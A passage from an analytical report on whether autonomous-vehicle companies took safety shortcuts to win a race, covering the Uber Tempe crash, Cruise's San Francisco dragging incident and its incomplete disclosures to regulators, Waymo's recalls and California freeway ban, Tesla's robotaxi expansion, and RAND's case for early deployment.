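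The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a track, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

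### The safety driver and the people supervising

The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car shows the driver looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, and continuously from about six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

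The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. It said the company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers weakly and failed to plan for automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

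Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed video from inside its cars and caught 18 safety drivers breaking its rule on phone use. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in the field.

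The division's crash record gave much less warning. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Uber's cars struck something only twice, a bent post and a parked car. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States cover about 90 million miles for every road death, so Uber's cars could have been many times as dangerous as human drivers and still have killed nobody before Herzberg's death. An executive trying to estimate q, the amount by which a shortcut raises the chance of a serious accident, would have learned more from the phone violations than from the crash record.

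### Which of Uber's choices were made for speed

The clearest example is Uber's decision to remove the second person from each test car. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the safety driver. It told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road. A company with more test cars gathers experience sooner, and Ammann argued that this would give it a lasting lead.

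The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. A colleague in the passenger seat might have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television. Removing that person fits the definition of a safety shortcut, although Uber may have believed that the tablet made the second operator unnecessary.

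The NTSB attributed Uber's decision to disable Volvo's automatic braking system to technical complexity. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as the radar in Uber's self-driving system, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash. Uber could have solved them before testing on public roads, though this would presumably have delayed the tests. The NTSB did not find that Uber had disabled the braking to save time.

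The one-second pause allowed Uber to test software on public streets while false alarms were still a problem. The NTSB thought that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system under development, but it objected that Uber had weakened several protections at once. The car relied on the safety driver in an emergency, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept the driver alert.

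### What the Waymo trial messages show

The messages about shortcuts came from an earlier period. Levandowski sent the best-known one on 1 March 2016, while he and Kalanick were negotiating Uber's purchase of Otto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kalanick tells court he ‘wasn’t aware’ of Uber report*. The Los Angeles Times quotes the court exhibit as "We need to think through the strategy", while Quartz and CBS News have "do need", but the rest of the wording is the same in all three.

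Other messages show how much both men wanted to be first. In February 2016 Levandowski wrote that "second place is first looser" (his spelling), and Kalanick agreed. They also wanted to "take over the world" one robot at a time, according to Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017).

An Uber executive's notes from a meeting about the deal also list "Cheat codes. Find them, use them" among Kalanick's instructions. Kalanick testified that he might have said this and described cheat codes as "elegant solutions to problems that haven't already been thought of". His example was using Uber's phone app to measure how long cars waited at red lights. Waymo's lawyer replied that a cheat code lets a player skip ahead without doing the work.

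Waymo was trying to prove that Uber had taken its designs, so the shortcut its lawyers described was theft rather than skipped testing. The companies settled the case in February 2018 without a verdict, five weeks before Herzberg's death.

In a message shown at the trial, Levandowski had complained to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that the team was moving too slowly because of "risk aversion and lack of urgency", according to The Verge. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, testified that he and Levandowski "had different points of view on safety". But Levandowski's message was about Google's team, and in it he did not say which precautions he would have dropped.

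Uber took the second person out of its cars after it had fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick had resigned as chief executive that June. The NTSB's account is therefore better evidence of why Uber made the change than the two men's messages are.

Like Uber, Waymo talked about a race. In a court filing, Waymo (2017) planned to ask Levandowski to agree that companies were racing to be "the first to successfully commercialize self-driving cars", and to ask whether a proven safety record was one of the factors for success. The questions were part of a legal strategy, but they suggest that a company could believe it was in a race without believing that safety work would make it lose.

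### From Tempe to Aurora

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing there on 26 March, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 with two people in each car and cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Before the crash, Uber had tested in five places at up to 45 mph. In November 2019, 20 months after the crash, it was still choosing to test only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

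Uber had tested with one person per car for about five months before the crash, then did no road testing for nine months. When testing resumed, each car had two people again. The shortcut lost Uber more time than it gained. This is only one outcome, though, and another company could have made the same change and been lucky enough to avoid a crash.

The software accounted for only part of the delay. Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018 and found that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Reforming the organisation took longer. Uber created an independent safety department and began building a formal risk management system, which it expected to finish by 2024.

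Uber never finished its autonomous vehicle programme. On 7 December 2020, it agreed to transfer the programme to Aurora, a competing developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash had set the programme back, but investors including Toyota still agreed to put $1 billion into it in April 2019. By the end of 2020, the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber was trying to stop losing money. Those pressures explain the timing of the transfer better than a crash nearly three years earlier does, although the programme might have been easier to defend if it had not lost so much time.

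Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had the least say over the test programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received the only criminal penalty.

### Two collisions in San Francisco

Cruise was further along than Uber had been. It could carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver, and in August 2023 the CPUC expanded its permission to do so. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise was still running the smaller fleet on 2 October.

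Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had represented Waymo against Uber, to investigate what happened that night and how the company responded. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Cruise published the findings in January 2024. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, then combined the two investigators' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and criticised several decisions that the investigators had treated as outside their remit.

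A Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan were side by side when their traffic light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

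The Cruise car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision with the woman as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. An error in its map contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere further to pull over. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged her at up to 7.7 mph.

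The software never recognised that she was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because her trapped body made a wheel slip, which registered as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### What a more cautious robotaxi could have done

Cruise said that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. But Exponent's figures, as Koopman reports them, show that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. That would have required an almost instant reaction. Koopman identified several earlier and later points at which a more cautious system would have acted differently:

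| Situation | What the Cruise car did | More cautious option |
|---|---|---|
| The woman was crossing its lane | Accelerated by 8 mph, predicting that she would be clear in time | Slow down, as California law requires |
| She and the Nissan were on a collision course | Did not consider that they might collide | Treat it as a hazard and slow down |
| The Nissan hit her | Kept its speed, then accelerated slightly | Brake, because nobody could predict where she would land |
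| It had hit something and stopped | Pulled over on its own | Wait for a remote assistant |

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging her. So if the car had waited a few seconds, she might have been spared the second set of injuries.

Cruise may have made the car pull over without waiting in order to keep roads clear, rather than to save development time. Stationary Cruise cars had blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged engineers to get the cars out of the way quickly. The feature may have created a worse safety problem than the blocked roads it was meant to prevent.

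Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons. A safety driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed the car before the first impact. Cruise had also had warnings, including its cars' repeated interference with emergency crews. But Koopman inferred the motive. Every robotaxi company has to remove the safety driver eventually to save the cost of employing one, and Cruise had the DMV's permission. The investigations do not establish how much longer Cruise would have needed to test before its software could handle a crash like this.

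### What Cruise told regulators

The contractors who assisted Cruise's cars remotely could see the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team did not learn of it until early the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators and city officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself".

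In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also showed journalists a video that ended at impact, and did not correct its public account after learning what happened next.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. Managers were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed Cruise's car, not the Nissan, for the crash. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging that day, which makes it less likely that Cruise had settled on a plan to hide it.

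Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse than its spoken briefings, because internet problems can't explain what the reports left out. Its first two reports to NHTSA, on 3 and 11 October, both omitted the dragging. A paralegal drafted the first with little supervision, but according to Koopman, internal messages show that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director both approved a draft that omitted the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent, made ten months earlier, mainly concerned the spoken briefings.

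Under this report's definition, hiding information is a shortcut only if it helps a company reach a milestone sooner. Cruise had been expanding quickly, and it kept its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called "extremely rare". Telling regulators everything might have led to a pause, so Cruise protected its schedule for three weeks by saying as little as possible, whether or not that was its aim.

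### The penalties

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce, about 900 people |
| May 2024 | News outlets reported a settlement with the injured woman of $8 million to $12 million |
| June 2024 | The CPUC approved a settlement that included a $112,500 penalty |
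| 30 September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports |
| 14 November 2024 | Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise paused driving nationwide soon after the DMV's order. Its chief executive resigned in November, and nine other people left in December, including senior staff in its legal, government affairs and safety teams.

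The three government penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise lost that much roughly every seven hours in 2023, when its adjusted operating loss was $2.7 billion. Even with the reported settlement, the direct legal costs equaled about two days of losses. Suspension cost far more, because Cruise still had to pay its engineers and maintain its cars while it earned almost nothing. Its adjusted loss in 2024, when it carried no paying passengers, was about $1.7 billion, less than the year before because it had cut staff and scaled back its plans.

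L, the cost of a serious accident to a company, therefore depends much more on how long regulators and the public keep its cars off the road than on the size of any fine.

### Why GM ended Cruise's robotaxi programme

On 10 December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand the service, but did not cite the crash. GM combined Cruise's technical work with its own on driver assistance, and in February 2025 Cruise laid off about half of its remaining staff.

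News reports often say Cruise cost GM more than $10 billion, but some call this spending and others losses. GM's reported adjusted operating losses for Cruise total about $9 billion for 2017 to 2023, and $10.7 billion including 2024. These totals exclude the price GM paid for Cruise and more than $1 billion in restructuring charges and write-offs. They include spending funded by outside investors, such as Honda and SoftBank, so they differ from the cash GM put in. The spending and loss figures largely describe the same money, so adding them together would count most of it twice.

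About $8 billion of the losses came before the crash. Cruise's annual loss had grown from $0.6 billion in 2017 to $1.9 billion in 2022, and it lost about another $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023. GM was already paying for a programme whose losses grew as it expanded. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, although Argo had had no comparable crash, so cost alone could persuade a carmaker to give up.

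The crash, the failure to disclose the dragging and the cost of the business probably had different effects:

- **The crash** showed that Cruise's cars could make a bad accident worse. It would have required a recall and some restriction on the service even if Cruise had been open about it. After the collision with the fire engine, the DMV had only asked Cruise to reduce its fleet.
- **The disclosure failure** probably turned a restriction into a long suspension. Quinn Emanuel called the DMV's order the result of a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman considers the communication failure arguably the main reason for the shutdown. But the DMV also judged the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended Cruise anyway.
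- **The economics** explain why GM eventually decided that returning to the market was not worth the money. A profitable service, or one close to profit, would have been much easier to rescue.

Cruise's competitors could expand while it was suspended, so the competition that GM cited was partly a result of the crash and its aftermath. But Cruise returned to supervised driving in other states in 2024, and GM gave it another $850 million that June, so the crash alone is unlikely to have ended the programme. Without the crash, GM might still have closed Cruise within a few years, but probably not in December 2024.

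Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo received permission to do the same. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 16 months after the paid rides began, when the company was losing more money than ever.

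## Waymo and Tesla: how each expanded and where each stands

Cruise's suspension in October 2023 left Waymo as the only company selling driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo has since become the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Tesla opened a much smaller service in 2025 and is adding cars quickly. Each company was early in some ways and late in others, so describing Waymo as slow and careful and Tesla as fast is too simple.

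### Whether Waymo was slow

Waymo reached its current size in these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel |
| April 2017 | Invited members of the public start riding near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| December 2018 | Paid rides start near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
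| October 2020 | Driverless rides near Phoenix open to the general public |
| August 2023 | The CPUC lets Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco |
| June 2024 | The San Francisco service opens to everyone |
| November 2024 | The Los Angeles service opens to everyone |
| March and June 2025 | Austin and Atlanta open |
| November 2025 | Public rides on freeways start |
| February 2026 | Waymo serves six metropolitan areas |
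| October 2026 | Waymo serves 15 |

Waymo started research and removed the driver early. It opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, 20 months before Cruise could charge for driverless rides. But Waymo was slow to add places. For more than three and a half years afterward, the Phoenix area was the only place where anyone could download its app and ride.

Waymo's expansion then sped up. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, about three quarters of all the rides it had ever given, and more than doubled its number of metropolitan areas in the first ten months of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counted 13 operating areas in November, so the total depends on how one divides them. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on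 public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). By August 2026 it had passed 200 million.

Waymo says it expands in stages, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto reported. In a new city, it has usually started with safety drivers, then let employees ride without one, then invited the public. It took a similar approach to freeways. A spokesperson said its cars had driven on California freeways for years before Waymo offered the public rides on them. This description doesn't include the criteria for moving from one stage to the next, so outsiders can't tell how often the process has delayed Waymo's expansion.

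In San Francisco, Cruise reached each stage before Waymo. The CPUC let Cruise give the public free driverless rides in June 2021 and let Waymo do the same in November 2022. Cruise could charge for driverless rides from June 2022, and Waymo from August 2023. Cruise's lead of 14 to 17 months ended when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, less than 11 weeks after Waymo got permission to charge. The dates don't show how much of Waymo's delay was due to caution, because Waymo also had a driverless service to run in Phoenix and the CPUC controlled part of the timing.

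### How much Waymo carries

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The figure comes from data that the company reports to the CPUC, analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, and 50 percent busier than September 2025. Its weekly rate was only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April, however, and because July and August were weak, rides for the quarter were 3 percent below the previous quarter.

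Waymo's cars are also driving empty more often. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of its miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Total mileage rose 18 percent, to 33.3 million, while the distance passengers travelled rose less than 5 percent. Some empty driving is unavoidable because a car has to reach its next passenger. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than riders wanted them, or may have been driving in areas it planned to open. The CPUC approved an expansion in August that took Waymo's territory from five counties to 18.

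Miles driven without a paying passenger affect the profitability of the business. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, which suggests that the need for help depends on how far the cars drive, whether or not anyone is paying. Network effects favour a larger fleet, but a fleet can grow so large that shorter waits no longer attract enough extra riders to pay for the added cars.

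Waymo has said it wants to give a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In February it was giving more than 400,000 across its six areas. If its fleet was then about the size of the 3,067 cars it had recalled in December, each car averaged roughly 19 rides a day. By November it had 4,488 cars, which at the same rate would give about 585,000 rides a week. Reaching a million with that fleet would take about 32 rides a day per car. These are rough estimates, but the rising share of empty miles in California makes such a jump hard to believe.

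### Who pays for Waymo

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Five years earlier, analysts had valued it at about $30 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo said in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) that three outside investment firms, Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia, led the round. But most of the money seems to have come from Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's expected share at $13 billion. If that is right, outsiders risked about $3 billion, a much weaker endorsement than $16 billion would have been. In October Waymo took out its first loan, for another $5 billion.

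Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits or losses. It reports them together with those of several smaller businesses under the name Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Not all of that loss is Waymo's. Other Bets' revenue grew by only 8 percent, to $372 million, even though Waymo's rides in California grew by about half, so fares may still be a modest part of that revenue. At a hypothetical average fare of $20, the California rides would have brought in about $82 million.

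If Waymo accounted for all of the third-quarter loss at Alphabet's Other Bets segment, the $21 billion it raised in 2026 would last about two and a half years at that rate. Other Bets loses money about three times as fast as Cruise did in 2023. GM gave up on Cruise, but Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter and can afford to wait. Waymo's survival so far is therefore partly due to Alphabet's wealth and doesn't yet show that being first to offer driverless service is profitable.

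### The school-bus recall

Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's own account, the software in a car that had stopped for a school bus could then determine that the car was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

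The first known case of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating other incidents in the city that took place from January 2026.

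On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

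NHTSA's finding is less damning than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query, and Waymo added cars and cities in that time. Most of the violations could have come after the fix even if it had halved their rate. The public version of the filing redacts NHTSA's total count, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The later incidents do show that the cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix.

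### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled cars again in May 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones has lasted longer.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this behavior to software that sometimes failed to recognize construction zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

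The recall report says that Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July. Waymo may have sent cars back without passengers first. It had installed the new software on every car by 29 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times. The three cars were on Highway 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated its software that day to keep cars out of closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

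The DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November and announced it on the 17th. Waymo had been offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It stopped them in all five areas, although the DMV has no authority outside California. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One concerned intersections where a police officer or someone else directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had already corrected that fault. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and on 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix. Waymo's interim remedy is to keep its cars off freeways.

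### What the ban costs Waymo

According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards, and it has set no date for a decision. Waymo can still sell rides on city streets and test on freeways with a trained employee at the wheel, whereas Cruise lost all its driverless service at once.

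The pause in freeway service earlier in the year gives a rough idea of how many rides Waymo would lose under a freeway ban. Its weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 13 percent below the April peak. Freeway service came back gradually during that time, and summer demand may have been weak anyway. A freeway ban therefore seems to reduce Waymo's rides in the state by roughly a tenth, while a full suspension would eliminate them all. In the safety-shortcut calculation, L is far smaller for a company whose regulator can close one kind of road and leave the rest open.

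The DMV had reasons to treat Waymo and Cruise differently. Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, the faults involved one kind of road, and the DMV had not accused Waymo of hiding what happened. But the DMV had also started with a milder restriction on Cruise, asking it to halve its fleet before suspending it. Waymo could face a wider order if its cars make the same mistake on city streets.

### Whether Waymo expanded faster than it could validate

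Waymo probably moved too quickly on freeways. It thought it had dealt with closed lanes in April, in June and again on 6 November, but each time its cars later drove into more closed lanes. The company judged the June fix good enough to return to freeways over the summer, and the incidents resumed in the autumn. Its tests evidently did not cover enough of the ways workers close a lane.

The freeway incidents in the spring happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, the places Waymo knows best, rather than in cities it had just entered. But it had offered the public freeway rides for only about five months. The school-bus fault came from a change to software that had previously handled the same situation better. A process that checks whether a city is ready may miss both kinds of failure. Ammann argued that every car learns what one car learns, but a company that updates thousands of cars at once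 can also spread a new fault as quickly as a new skill.

Growth also makes rare mistakes visible. Waymo drove nearly twice as far in California in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, so even at a constant error rate, its cars would have made nearly twice as many errors for people to film.

None of this shows that Waymo took a safety shortcut. Its internal safety committee twice took cars off freeways before any regulator ordered it to, and in October 2025 it decided to send out the school-bus fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo may have trusted its tests too much. But it had promised investors more than 20 additional cities during 2026, which gave it a reason to accept a fix as soon as it looked good enough.

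### Tesla's promises

Tesla sold an unfinished product to the public and promised to finish it later. In October 2016 it announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the software before writing it. Tesla then missed three dates given by Elon Musk, its chief executive. He said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In July 2025 he expected the service to reach about half the US population by the end of that year.

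The promise about hardware also failed. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the software. One model of late entry assumes that an early firm is stuck with its first version, which describes these owners fairly well.

Customers nevertheless kept buying the package, which is still a driver-assistance system. Its US price peaked at $15,000 in 2022. In April 2026 it had 1.1 million subscribers. If all of them paid the US price of $99 a month, Tesla would receive about $1.3 billion a year. The actual figure is probably lower, because Tesla has counted owners who paid once, up front, as subscribers.

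### From Austin to the Cybercab

Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla's count of miles driven without an onboard monitor starts on 22 January 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Waymo had opened its driverless service in Phoenix more than five years earlier.

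The unmonitored service grew quickly. The fleet had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July and passed a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. In September Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin. The two-seat car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over. Tesla has lately kept its short-term promises more reliably than its long-term ones. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that a new service in Dallas would start the next month, and by 2 December Cybercabs were carrying passengers there. Tesla planned to add them in Miami on 10 December.

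The size of Tesla's service is harder to establish. On 10 November Tesla first overtook Waymo in the number of driverless cars registered in Texas, and by mid-month it had 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs alone by the end of the month, but that riders had spotted only 518 of them. Riders won't have noticed every car in service, but a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that uses public records and riders' reports, put Tesla's whole fleet at just over 1,300 in early December, fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas two weeks earlier.

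Mileage is a better guide to the gap between the companies. Between late July and early September, Tesla's cars drove roughly 100,000 miles a week without monitors, while Waymo's drove about 2.5 million a week in California alone.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not say whether the total includes miles with a monitor aboard, or testing before paid rides began. If all 10 million miles were unmonitored, the fleet would have driven 9 million miles in three months, about seven times its summer pace. The total therefore probably includes some supervised driving.

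Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. Its fast growth there doesn't show how it would fare under California's permit stages. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists little evidence for this: four reports, three of them social media posts that the petitioner supplied, and no crashes. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate.

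Tesla is expanding its capacity to build Cybercabs even though demand is uncertain. It plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab. It is also putting €3 billion into its factory near Berlin, including a new plant that could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

### What early release earned Tesla

Selling driver assistance early brought Tesla revenue from customers, who paid for both the cars and the software. Waymo had no such revenue and had to raise billions from Alphabet and other investors. Tesla's commercial reward for releasing early did not depend on being first to deploy autonomous vehicles.

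Tesla's shareholders have also valued the prospect of autonomy, though the share price is a noisy measure of it. The shares fell about 9 percent in October 2024, the day after Tesla unveiled the Cybercab with less detail than investors had hoped for. They rose about 8 percent on the first trading day after the Austin launch. In November 2025 shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, with targets that include a million robotaxis in operation and 10 million subscriptions to the driver assistance package. Tesla has so far reached little more than 1,000 robotaxis and about 1 million subscriptions.

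Early release gave Tesla far more driving data than any competitor, from millions of customers' cars. Yet Tesla began driverless service more than five years after Waymo, which started its own with a few hundred cars. This counts against Ammann's expectation that the company with the largest fleet would learn fastest, but it isn't a clean test. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar, so Tesla may have taken on a harder problem. Miles driven under an owner's supervision may also be less useful for training the software to drive when nobody is there to take over.

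The data may be helping Tesla now. Tesla went from its first unmonitored rides to a fleet of more than 1,300 cars in under a year, while Waymo took about four and a half years after opening in Phoenix to reach roughly 1,500. But Tesla also had other advantages. It builds its own cars, and by 2026 Waymo had spent years getting passengers and officials in Austin and elsewhere used to cars with nobody at the wheel. Despite Waymo's five-year lead, Tesla registered more driverless cars in Texas than Waymo did.

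## Crash records and the argument that delay costs lives

Besides competing with each other, Tesla and Waymo have a safety reason to expand quickly. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, delaying them means more people die. Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo.

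Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who wrote in the *New York Times* that there is "a public health imperative" to expand the use of driverless cars quickly. The neurosurgeon compares the cars to a treatment that works so well that researchers end its trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. Schneier thought the article sounded as if Waymo had paid for it, but the argument is older than Waymo's public driverless service. RAND, a US research organisation, published the most detailed version.

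### RAND's case for early release

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions about the future. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the results:

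| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than a human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Cars account for 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves more lives partly because cars improve faster once they are on the road, which is Ammann's argument applied to public safety instead of profit. But the early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones go on sale, so much of the difference comes from starting to replace human drivers 20 years sooner.

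Early release saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions that Kalra and Groves modeled. Over 30 years, it saved more in all of them, often by more than half a million, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

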